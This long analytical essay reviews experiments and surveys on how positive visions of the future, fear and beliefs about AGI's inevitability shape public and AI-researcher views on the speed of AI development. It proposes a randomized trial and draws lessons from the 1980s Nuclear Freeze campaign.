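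| The basic outcomes | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The same outcomes for zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% (may be chance) | Not tested | Not tested |
| A reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| A very good long-term future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% (may be chance) |

The good future had a large effect on both the public and the students. The reminder alone roughly doubled the share in both national samples, and describing a very good future raised it further. But only the participants who read about the good future also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which may explain part of the further rise.

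So people do judge the loss of the future to be worse when that future is good, at least if they have not thought much about extinction. This does not show that they would go slower. Participants were told to assume the good future, so the experiment could not test whether they would have believed in it. They also did not have to give anything up and were not asked about speed. In the decision model, a more valuable future makes both disaster and delay worse, and Schubert and colleagues measured only the effect on how people judged disaster.

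In the good-future version, if 80 percent of people died, humanity would recover to its original size and then reach the same wonderful future. Most participants therefore judged a long delay and billions of deaths to be a smaller loss than never reaching that future, which does favour caution. Their judgement matches Bostrom's reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, but a builder thinking of her own family may judge differently.

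Most of the people devoted to reducing existential risk found extinction uniquely bad before reading anything about a good future. Only 65 of them answered the question, but a developer who already fears extinction may resemble them more than she does the public. If so, reading about a good future would do little to change how bad she thinks extinction would be.

People may keep the same priorities even after they come to see more at stake in extinction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. To make the much larger stakes of extinction clearer, they first asked some participants the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. Answering the city question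 first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But it had no detectable effect when participants weighed extinction against healthcare, education and other issues. On a scale from −3 to 3, where higher numbers favour preventing extinction, the averages were 0.64 with the city question and 0.54 without it.

In another of their experiments, some of the 568 American participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of an outcome by its importance, and the rest did not. The training did not change participants' priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12 percent to 5 percent. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. If the same is true of engineers' views on speed, a vision could persuade an engineer that the future is worth more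 than she thought without changing how fast she wants to go.

### What AI researchers will support

The experiment with AI researchers was part of a survey about whether AI systems could have subjective experience, such as feeling pain. In May 2024, for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, along with 825 American adults. Participants imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Some learned nothing more, some learned that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, and some learned that it had none. All participants then rated their support for the project from −2 to 2.

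| Who answered | What they learned about safeguards | Support | Oppose | Neither, or don't know | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Nothing | 54% | 20% | 26% | 0.52 |
| AI researchers | The company had none | 22% | 56% | 22% | −0.60 |
| AI researchers | The company had them | 56% | 18% | 26% | 0.54 |
| Public | Nothing | 42% | 34% | 24% | 0.04 |
| Public | The company had none | 21% | 60% | 19% | −0.70 |
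| Public | The company had them | 48% | 30% | 22% | 0.25 |

Among researchers and the public combined, learning that there were no safeguards lowered support by 0.9 points compared with learning nothing, while learning that there were safeguards made no detectable difference. Perhaps many participants assume a company has reasonable safeguards unless they hear otherwise.

The researchers' support depended on how the company ran the project. More than half backed it when they knew nothing about safeguards, and more than half opposed it when they knew there were none. If their views on speed work the same way, a story about a well-run AI project may not affect them much, but one that makes them notice what their own company lacks might affect them more.

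That goes well beyond what the experiment tested, however. The safeguards protected the AI system from suffering, not people from AI. Supporting a project is also different from wanting it to finish sooner, and nobody's salary depended on the imaginary company. Only 6.2 percent of the researchers who received an invitation took part. Dreksler and colleagues recommend that future surveys focus on people developing frontier AI, since their own sample was more general.

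### Good news about AI

Experiments on the public have tested good news about AI more directly. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of 2,142 Americans a positive message about AI's effects on the environment. The message made them more optimistic about those effects, but also less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. In an earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Because that experiment compared a hopeful message with a frightening one, it can't show which of them changed people's minds.

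Hope worked differently when the message was about the danger of extinction. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* presents a master's dissertation at Oxford that tested emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The hopeful appeal raised support for regulation the most, partly by making people think that regulation would work. So good news about people's ability to control AI may increase support for restraint, even though good news about AI itself may reduce it.

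Warnings about the more distant future have had modest effects. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about existential risk made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey of 2,440 American adults by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. Forecasts that transformative AI would arrive sooner made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but barely affected their support for retraining or a basic income. An engineer who hears that AI is coming soon may also feel more anxious without wanting a different policy.

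Events that have already happened may be more persuasive. In experiments for *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), Americans who learned about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more supportive of stopping AI development altogether. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, gives a weaker example. Its first script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which did not convince conservatives. A later script, which people found much more persuasive, replaced the warnings with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The scripts were tested weeks apart, so something else may have changed in the meantime. Still, a vision of companies holding back might be more believable if it included a real case of companies doing so.

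### Making a distant future feel close

Most visions describe other people's lives, but Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (*The As-If Machine*, 2026) tested an AI system that helps people write about their own lives in a possible future. A participant first answers questions about her circumstances. The system writes an opening based on her answers, predicts how events would affect her and plans a plot. She then continues the story, and whenever she pauses, the system suggests a few words, which she can accept or ignore.

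In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the second, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted everyday life. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the writers with people who read a ready-made story on the same topic, and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the effects as fractions of the usual spread between individuals:

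| Outcome | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: support for it | 0.16 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
| Satellites: how close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellites: support for protecting them | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but they increased support much more for protecting satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security divides people less. They also measured support with two questions in the first experiment and seven in the second, which makes the results harder to compare. In a related experiment with 1,654 American parents, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) found that AI-generated letters from the future, some supposedly written by the parent's own child, increased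 empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations.

Both futures in *The As-If Machine* were bad, but the ready-made story about science was hopeful. It described a girl whose cancer was cured by a new immunotherapy, and it was meant to encourage support for science. Judging by the figures in the table, it did no more for science funding than writing about a celebrity did. That is discouraging for visions of AI that rely on moving stories about cures, at least if they are meant to change what people think should be done.

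In the science experiment, the effect also depended on familiarity with the topic. Writing the story increased support among people who knew little about science funding, by 0.32 compared with reading and 0.21 compared with unrelated writing, but had almost no effect among people who knew more. In the satellite experiment, the better-informed participants became more supportive as well.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found a similar pattern with AI at a public event at Harvard. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed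 the audience before and after the event, and could match both sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended.

The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. People who had known less about the subject were more likely to become more worried:

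| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The study had no comparison group, and attendees may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted. They had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Even before the talk, their median estimate was between 40 and 60 percent, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. The event presented a danger rather than a positive vision, and the survey did not ask how fast AI development should go.

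Ten self-described experts are too few to show that experts resist persuasion. But AI developers know more about AI than almost any audience a researcher could recruit, so a single essay or talk would probably have less effect on them than researchers found in the public. A vision may have more influence on someone who has just joined an AI company than on someone who has argued about these questions for ten years.

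### The missing trial

A search for trials that showed AI researchers or engineers a positive vision and then measured how fast they wanted to go found none. Such a trial would need to separate the good future from the route to it, because the decision model suggests that they could have opposite effects. Researchers could do this by assigning participants at random to read one of four texts of equal length:

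| | Says nothing about restraint | Describes rivals holding back under an agreement that inspectors check |
|---|---|---|
| **Says nothing about a good future** | A history of computer chips | The agreement alone |
| **Describes a good future in detail** | Life in 2045 alone | Life in 2045, reached through the agreement |

If people who read only about life in 2045 wanted to go faster than those who read about chips, the good future would have backfired. If reading about the agreement made people want to go slower by the same amount with or without the good future, advocates of restraint could leave the good future out. The best result for advocates of positive visions would be if people were most cautious after reading about both the good future and the agreement.

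The trial would need about 800 participants, half of whom would read about the good future, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. The same participants could be used to test the effect of the agreement. Recruiting them would take about 13,000 invitations at the participation rate in Dreksler and colleagues' survey. Detecting an effect of 0.08, the average in the experiments on hope and climate change, would take about 5,000 participants and 80,000 invitations. Testing whether the two ingredients strengthen each other would take about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size from one of them. The invitation should mention only that the survey is about AI, as Dreksler and colleagues' did, so that it does not mainly attract people who like hopeful visions.

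To measure views on speed, researchers could start with questions from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which asked people how far they support public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. But an engineer may want regulation for everyone and still want her own company to move at full speed until regulation takes effect. The trial should also ask whether she would support delaying her company's next model by six months, first if its main rival also waited and then if it did not.

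Researchers could also ask participants how easily they pictured the future, whether they believed in it, how likely they thought rivals were to build AI anyway, and how much they thought would be lost in a year's delay. The answers could show why a vision fails to persuade some readers. Participants could also make a real decision, such as whether to give part of their payment to a group that campaigns to slow AI down or to one that campaigns against restrictions.

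Researchers should repeat the questions after three months and after a year. In these follow-ups, they could also ask whether participants had requested more time for safety tests, signed an open letter, changed teams or resigned. The answers would have to be anonymous, since employees might worry about what their managers would think.

Colleagues also talk to each other. If an engineer who read about computer chips heard about the agreement from a colleague, the difference between the groups would shrink. Assigning whole teams to the same text would reduce this problem, but it would require more participants and probably the company's permission. The companies that gave permission might be those already most willing to consider slowing down.

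## What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys can't replace the missing trial, but they show what AI researchers already believe about the future and how fast they want AI to develop. Those beliefs limit how much a positive vision could influence them. Researchers who already expect AI to go well may learn little from another hopeful essay, and those who think AGI is mostly hype may not finish reading it.

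### Speed and outcomes in 2023

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year. Participants chose the rate of worldwide AI progress over the next five years that would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future" (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They had to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally.

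| Preferred rate of progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more researchers preferred a faster pace (39 percent) than a slower one (35 percent). Because they were assuming that every project would change speed together, they didn't have to worry that slowing down would hand the lead to someone less careful. About two thirds still preferred the current speed or a faster one, so most of them had some other reason for not wanting to slow down. They may have been impatient for the benefits or seen little danger.

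Far more researchers wanted more safety research than wanted AI progress to slow down. Seventy percent thought society should give safety research higher priority, up from 49 percent in a similar survey in 2016. So at least 35 percent wanted more safety research but did not want AI to slow down. A vision that made researchers care more about safety might therefore lead to more safety research without slowing AI down.

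Participants also assigned probabilities to five possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, ranging from extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to extremely bad, such as extinction. Most researchers (64 percent) gave some probability to both extremes. While 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, almost half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

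Most researchers therefore don't need a vision of the future to believe that AI could go extremely well, but many aren't confident that it will. The median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome was only 10 percent, down from 20 percent in 2016, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5 percent. To raise the first figure, a vision would have to give researchers reasons to think a very good outcome is likely, not just describe one.

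Fifty-five percent of researchers thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Researchers may therefore be unwilling to listen to outsiders, and may dismiss an essayist's hopes as readily as the public's concerns. Senior researchers gave extremely bad outcomes about the same probability as junior ones did, which differs from what Samuel Marks observed among employees of AI developers. Concern may be related to seniority only inside the companies, or his impression may have been wrong.

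The sample may also lean towards people who worry about AI. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, so roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them were based on the outlook of people who fear an AI apocalypse. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates how many researchers fear extinction, and probably how many want to slow down. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they could compare responded at similar rates, but that can't show whether people with Dietterich's opinions were more likely to decline.

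### Whether the hopeful wanted more speed

In their main results, Grace and colleagues report researchers' hopes and how fast they want AI to progress separately, and do not compare them. One might expect hopeful researchers to prefer a slower pace if positive visions make people careful, or a faster pace if such visions make people hasty.

The totals still show that many optimists did not want AI to go faster. Of all the researchers, 68 percent were optimists and 39 percent wanted more speed. Even if everyone who wanted more speed was an optimist, at least 29 percent of all researchers were optimists who did not want it. That is more than two in five of the optimists.

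At the other extreme, if every researcher who was not an optimist wanted more speed, only 7 percent of all researchers would have been optimists who also wanted it. The share of optimists who wanted more speed could therefore be anywhere between about 10 and 57 percent, which is compatible with either hypothesis. This arithmetic assumes that the people who answered the question about speed resembled the rest. They should have, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, according to its *FAQ*.

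### Belief that AGI is inevitable

A later survey bears more directly on fatalistic acceleration. In June and July 2024, researchers at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take part. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3 percent finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 people. Of these, 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations, so the survey mostly describes academics, not the staff of AI companies.

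Eighty-seven percent of these researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public in a survey the year before. Fewer than 1 percent thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the public.

Despite their enthusiasm for AI, more researchers disagreed (about 40 percent) than agreed (29 percent) that people should develop it as quickly as possible (Tech Brew, 2025). Few seemed to think much about pace. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked what one thing about AI worried them most, 1.6 percent named its rapid development and 1 percent named the possibility that progress would stall.

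Of the researchers surveyed, 51 percent agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Fatalistic acceleration would produce this pattern, but the question was vague. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, and Tech Brew points out that they did not ask when it would arrive, so the 51 percent could include both people who expect AGI in three years and people who expect it in 300.

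People can also think AGI is inevitable without wanting researchers to aim for it. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, in which 77 percent said they would rather design AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue AGI directly.

Only 5 percent of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1 percent of those who thought it was not. Most of those who thought AGI was inevitable therefore don't fit the description of a builder who fears catastrophe and hurries anyway. By this measure, only about one researcher in forty both thought AGI was inevitable and worried most about existential risk or alignment, and fewer still would also have wanted top speed.

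Asking only for researchers' greatest worry is a strict measure, though. In the 2023 survey, 38 percent of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 10 percent. A researcher can believe that and still worry more about misinformation, which she sees every day. Misinformation was also the most widely shared concern in 2023, when 86 percent of researchers thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan and colleagues dislike questions about the probability of extinction because, they say, such questions treat researchers as if they could foresee the future and hide how unsure they are. But asking only for the greatest worry hides how many people take extinction seriously without putting it first.

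Fatalists who fear catastrophe may also be more common at frontier AI companies. More than a thousand employees of those companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asked for the means to slow automated AI development. But the signatories were self-selected, so their number doesn't show how common their view is.

### Why inevitability and speed might go together

The simplest explanation of the UCL correlation is that believing AGI is inevitable makes people want it sooner. As in Mechanize's argument, getting from inevitability to wanting AGI sooner requires another premise, such as that sooner is better. If the belief does make people want AGI sooner, a vision that showed people deciding whether and when to build it could make some researchers more patient.

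One result from the AI Impacts survey suggests where such fatalism might come from. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report researchers' estimates of how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. Researchers thought halving the fall in computing costs would have made the most difference, and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms the least. A researcher who thinks cheap chips matter more than the work of her whole profession may well conclude her own restraint would achieve nothing. But participants thought every input had contributed substantially, so most did not regard researchers as irrelevant.

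Wanting to build quickly could also lead someone to believe that AGI would come anyway. Two thirds of the researchers in the UCL survey agreed that people who create AI systems should be accountable for the systems' effects in the world. Someone who holds that view and wants to build quickly may find the belief convenient because it leaves her with less to answer for. Changing the belief would not slow such a person down. Kulveit suspected Mechanize's founders of reasoning this way.

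Confidence in the technology could also lead researchers both to think AGI inevitable and to want it developed at top speed. Suppose half of all researchers are enthusiasts, and 80 percent of them think AGI inevitable and 50 percent want top speed. The other half are sceptics, and the figures for them are 20 percent and 10 percent. Suppose also that within each half, people who think AGI inevitable are no more likely than the rest to want top speed. Overall, 50 percent of researchers would then think AGI inevitable and 30 percent would want top speed, very close to the UCL survey's results. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 42 percent would want top speed, compared with 18 percent of everyone else, even though neither opinion affected the other.

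The answers about hype fit this explanation well. Ten percent of the researchers who thought AGI was not inevitable named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 2 percent of those who thought it was. Many of the doubters seem to think that companies oversell AI, which would explain why they neither expect AGI nor want to rush. They would see a glowing picture of 2045 as more hype. The danger with enthusiasts is that a vision that increased their confidence in AI could make them both more fatalistic and more impatient.

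O'Donovan and colleagues do not report whether researchers who think AGI is inevitable also expect more benefit from AI. Knowing this would help show whether those researchers are enthusiasts.

People may also adopt these opinions as a package. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, observes that the online argument over existential risk has begun to turn tribal, with each side calling the other "doomers" or "accelerationists". A researcher who identifies with accelerationists may adopt their views on inevitability along with their views on speed. Her reaction to a vision of the future might then depend less on its content than on which side its author belongs to.

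Part of the correlation may arise because participants rated their agreement with both statements, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. That can't be the full explanation, because the researchers who thought AGI inevitable also differed in what they wrote in their own words. For example, 5 percent of them mentioned privacy, compared with 2 percent of the others. Fatalism has no obvious connection to privacy, so the two groups probably differ in other ways too, perhaps in where they live or what they work on.

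Confidence in the technology seems the most likely main cause because it explains the answers on both hype and speed, but the other causes remain possible. Researchers could test the role of fatalism by giving a random half of participants a short history of technologies that societies held back. If those participants became less sure that AGI was inevitable and also less keen on speed, fatalism would be part of the cause. If they only became less sure, fatalism would matter less than it appears to.

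### Researchers closer to the frontier

Interviews reach fewer people than surveys but can give more direct access to researchers at AI companies. For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and three American universities about recursive self-improvement. Twenty ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common concern was that it would make every other danger arrive faster and leave less time to respond.

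Sixteen of the 25 researchers expressed doubts at some point that improvements in AI would keep leading to further improvements, but at least 11 of those 16 still ranked automated AI research among the worst risks.

Field's interviewees were divided about what would happen if AI systems could do AI research better without human supervision than with it. The pessimists expected companies to remove people from the process and lose control. The optimists thought people could still set the goals and would gain faster science and better medicine. Yet nearly everyone expected AI to improve faster than people could evaluate, measure and govern it. So some of these researchers were hopeful about the outcome and also concerned about the pace. Advocates of positive visions want to produce this combination, although Field does not report how many interviewees wanted to slow down. In November 2026, Conitzer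 likewise observed that many people involved in recursive self-improvement were asking whether humanity should start it.

People in universities discussed the subject less and doubted it more than people in the leading companies did. Field's interviewees offered several reasons:

- People who believe in the technology are likelier to join a company, where they can influence it and earn far more.
- Company researchers have watched their own systems exceed expectations. One interviewee stressed the "first-person experience of how fast things have gone inside the labs".
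- Companies have investors to impress, so they have every incentive to exaggerate.

The first two reasons could both contribute to fatalism among builders. Companies recruit people who already expect AGI, and who then see evidence for it at work every week. An essay about a slower path would have to persuade these readers despite that experience. It might be more persuasive if it explained how a company could hold back the systems they have watched improve.

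However, researchers in industry aren't always more concerned than others. In the UCL survey, they were more likely than other researchers to think the public worried too much about the risks of AI. That survey covered companies of every kind, and an engineer who uses AI to sort parcels may have little in common with one who trains frontier models at Anthropic.

Field's interviews also suggest two obstacles that a credible vision would have to overcome. Six interviewees expected that whichever company, government or AI system first achieved recursive self-improvement would gain a permanent lead over everyone else. Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that this expectation gives builders a strong reason to cut corners on safety. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed what companies would do with AI systems able to do AI research, only four expected a full public release. Secrecy about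 such systems would make restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

On the other hand, all 25 agreed that the American government and the public should know more about what AI companies are developing, and that the government should be better able to forecast AI's abilities and build safeguards. A story in which inspectors can check what rivals are doing would therefore build on something these researchers already want. They might still doubt that such inspections could happen. Field writes that the technology to verify an international agreement does not yet exist at scale.

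Twenty-five people are too few to represent AI researchers, and those who agree to a long conversation about self-improving AI probably take it more seriously than their colleagues do. The interviewees might also answer differently now, because AI has since passed some of the milestones they proposed as warning signs, such as matching the best human contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

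### A majority for slowing down in 2026

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A search did not find the original survey, so it is unclear who took part, exactly what question they answered and how many people declined. This makes it hard to tell whether the apparent increase from 2023, when 35 percent preferred a slower pace, reflects a large change of mind.

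Even the questions that are clear differ a good deal:

| Survey | What researchers judged | Answers closest to wanting less speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Which rate of worldwide progress would make them most optimistic, if it changed for every project equally | 35% chose a slower rate |
| UCL, June and July 2024 | Whether people should develop AI as quickly as possible | About 40% disagreed |
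| Survey reported in November 2026 | Frontier AI development | More than half favoured slowing or stopping it |

A researcher who was happy with the current pace could have disagreed with the statement in the UCL survey but would not have counted as wanting a slower pace in 2023. A researcher who wants companies to stop training ever larger models, but also wants faster progress in medical AI, would favour slowing frontier AI in 2026. She might well have chosen "somewhat faster" in 2023, when the question covered all AI progress and did not offer stopping as an option.

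Small differences in wording can change researchers' answers a lot. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned participants to one of two questions about when AI would outperform people at every task. One group was asked in which year this would reach a given probability, and the other was asked how likely it was by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34. If a change of format can double the expected wait, wording could easily account for a difference of 15 or 20 points between two surveys about speed too.

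Survey results also depend on who takes part. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 272 international experts judged catastrophic risks from AI to be far above the levels that people usually tolerate, but this was a mixed panel, not a cross-section of AI researchers. A survey of people who study AI risk would probably find more support for slowing down than a survey of everyone who had published a paper on computer vision.

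The speed that researchers were judging has also changed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long people take to do the tasks that AI agents can complete alone. Field reports that this time has doubled about every six months since 2019, and that some analysts think it has doubled about every four months since 2024. Even at the slower rate, agents in November 2026 could complete tasks more than sixty times as long as in October 2023. A researcher who chose "current speed" in 2023 could now want AI to slow down even though she still prefers the same pace.

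It is plausible, then, that opinion really shifted, but these figures don't show by how much or why. Researchers' forecasts can also change a lot while their views on safety research barely move. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers' forecast for AI that could outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Yet the share who wanted more priority for safety research rose only from 68 to 70 percent, and the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent. A vision that made a good future feel closer might have just as little effect on the priority they wanted safety research to have.

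Neither AI Impacts nor the UCL researchers showed a randomly chosen group a positive vision of the future, so their surveys can't show whether one would change the speed that researchers prefer. AI Impacts could cheaply run a simple trial in which participants are randomly assigned one of two texts to read, since it already gives different questions to randomly chosen groups. If as many people took part as in 2023 and all of them answered the question about speed, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.11 standard deviations.

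## Visions of the future in social movements

Few people will give up their evenings or risk arrest for a cause that looks lost, so campaigners face a fatalism much like that of AI researchers who think AGI is inevitable. Some movements have still got millions of people to act, and their history may show whether a picture of a better world helped. That history covers years of marches, votes and treaties, whereas most of the experiments on hope ended within minutes.

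### Deciding that things can change

The sociologist Doug McAdam uses the term cognitive liberation for the change that occurs when people come to see their situation as unjust and believe they can change it by acting together. A tenant with a broken boiler may think of it as bad luck. She is ready to join a rent strike once she blames the landlord and thinks he would give in if the whole building stopped paying. In *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement*, McAdam (1999) names the emotions involved as anger at the injustice and hope that collective action can end it. The tenant can hope that a strike would work without imagining an ideal building.

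Other sociologists give less weight to what people think. Those who stress resources argue that grievances are always common, and that movements appear when some aggrieved people get money, members and places to meet. Those who stress political opportunity point to wars, economic crises and other upheavals that weaken the people in power. If these sociologists are right, a vision that raises hope without improving a movement's chances will achieve little.

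In *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency, 1930-1970*, McAdam traces the American civil rights movement to a combination of new political opportunities, a stronger belief among black Americans that they could influence politics, and the growth of black churches, black colleges and Southern chapters of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Martin Luther King Jr. gave the movement a vision, which he called the "beloved community", but many of the people who heard it already met every week at church.

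The churches became centres of protest only after ministers and congregations came to see a church as a proper place to organise one. McAdam criticises scholars who explain recruitment by showing that people join when they know somebody active, because this can't explain how the first people joined. He also thinks scholars have paid too much attention to opportunity and too little to threat, which can mobilise people too, especially in democracies.

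An engineer who reads an essay about 2045 alone has no group to act with. On McAdam's account, the essay should be more likely to lead to action if her whole team discusses it, and if a government is already considering limits on AI.

### A simple demand backed by fear

In December 1979, the defence researcher Randall Forsberg spoke to a meeting of American peace groups that wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She urged them to demand the same of the Soviet Union, saying that most Americans would then agree with them. The following April, she and three peace groups published a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, which would preserve the balance between them and could allow deep cuts later.

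In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Wittner recounts how quickly the Nuclear Freeze campaign grew. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. That June, nearly a million people demonstrated in New York, and in the autumn the campaign won referendums in nine of the ten states that held them. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72 percent in favour and 20 percent against.

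Much of the campaign's support came from fear. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, cites a Gallup poll from September 1981 in which 70 percent of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility, and 30 percent thought the chances were good or certain. Officials in Reagan's new administration were talking about fighting and winning such a war. The campaign gave frightened people something to do, and Cortright thinks its demand spread because ordinary people could easily understand and accept it.

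A freeze was a meagre positive vision, though, because it would leave the world with as many nuclear weapons as it already had. In the climate experiments that Geiger and colleagues pooled, messages about keeping conditions as they are did worst, although possibly by chance. The Freeze suggests that such messages can succeed when people expect things to get much worse. The campaign also addressed the fear of rivals by asking both countries to stop together.

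*The possibility of nuclear war*, a study of how people coped with the nuclear threat, suggests that people can be afraid without being fatalistic. Those who were more distressed about the threat tended to believe more strongly that they and others could do something about it. They also trusted political leaders less. This is only a correlation, and activism may have made people both more worried and more confident.

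The timing of the campaign supports the sociologists who stress opportunity and threat. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate had endorsed a mutual freeze on strategic weapons in 1970, but no comparable movement followed. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, treats the whole period from 1963 to 1980 as one of public apathy about nuclear weapons. Reagan's hostility to arms control cannot explain how the campaign began, since Forsberg told an interviewer for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1987) that it started in the spring of 1980, before his election. She and her colleagues were reacting to the trouble even a weak arms treaty had run into in Washington. But his election probably helps explain why an old idea suddenly attracted millions of people.

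### What historians credit for the change in policy

The campaign alarmed the White House. Wittner reports that David Gergen, who ran its communications, told an interviewer years later that many officials had seen the campaign as a mortal threat to their plans for new weapons. In 1982 the administration set up a group of officials from several departments to argue against the campaign. That April, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

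Yet the campaign never won a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a resolution in 1983 that did nothing to restrain the build-up, and the Senate rejected a similar one. In 1984 Reagan easily beat a Democrat who supported the freeze, and the campaign lost momentum. The large cuts in weapons came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in the Soviet Union in March 1985.

Wittner credits both the movement and Gorbachev. Gorbachev often met Western peace campaigners, followed some of their advice and said he had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations into his thinking. In another article, *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Wittner describes how West European leaders pressed Reagan to resume missile talks in 1981. Cortright, who led the disarmament group SANE at the time, argues that the movement created the political climate for arms reduction and that Reagan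 adjusted to it. In *Dreams for a Decade*, Freeman counts Reagan and Gorbachev among the people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Freeman credits such people, inside and outside government, with moving the United States and the Soviet Union from limiting their arsenals to reducing them.

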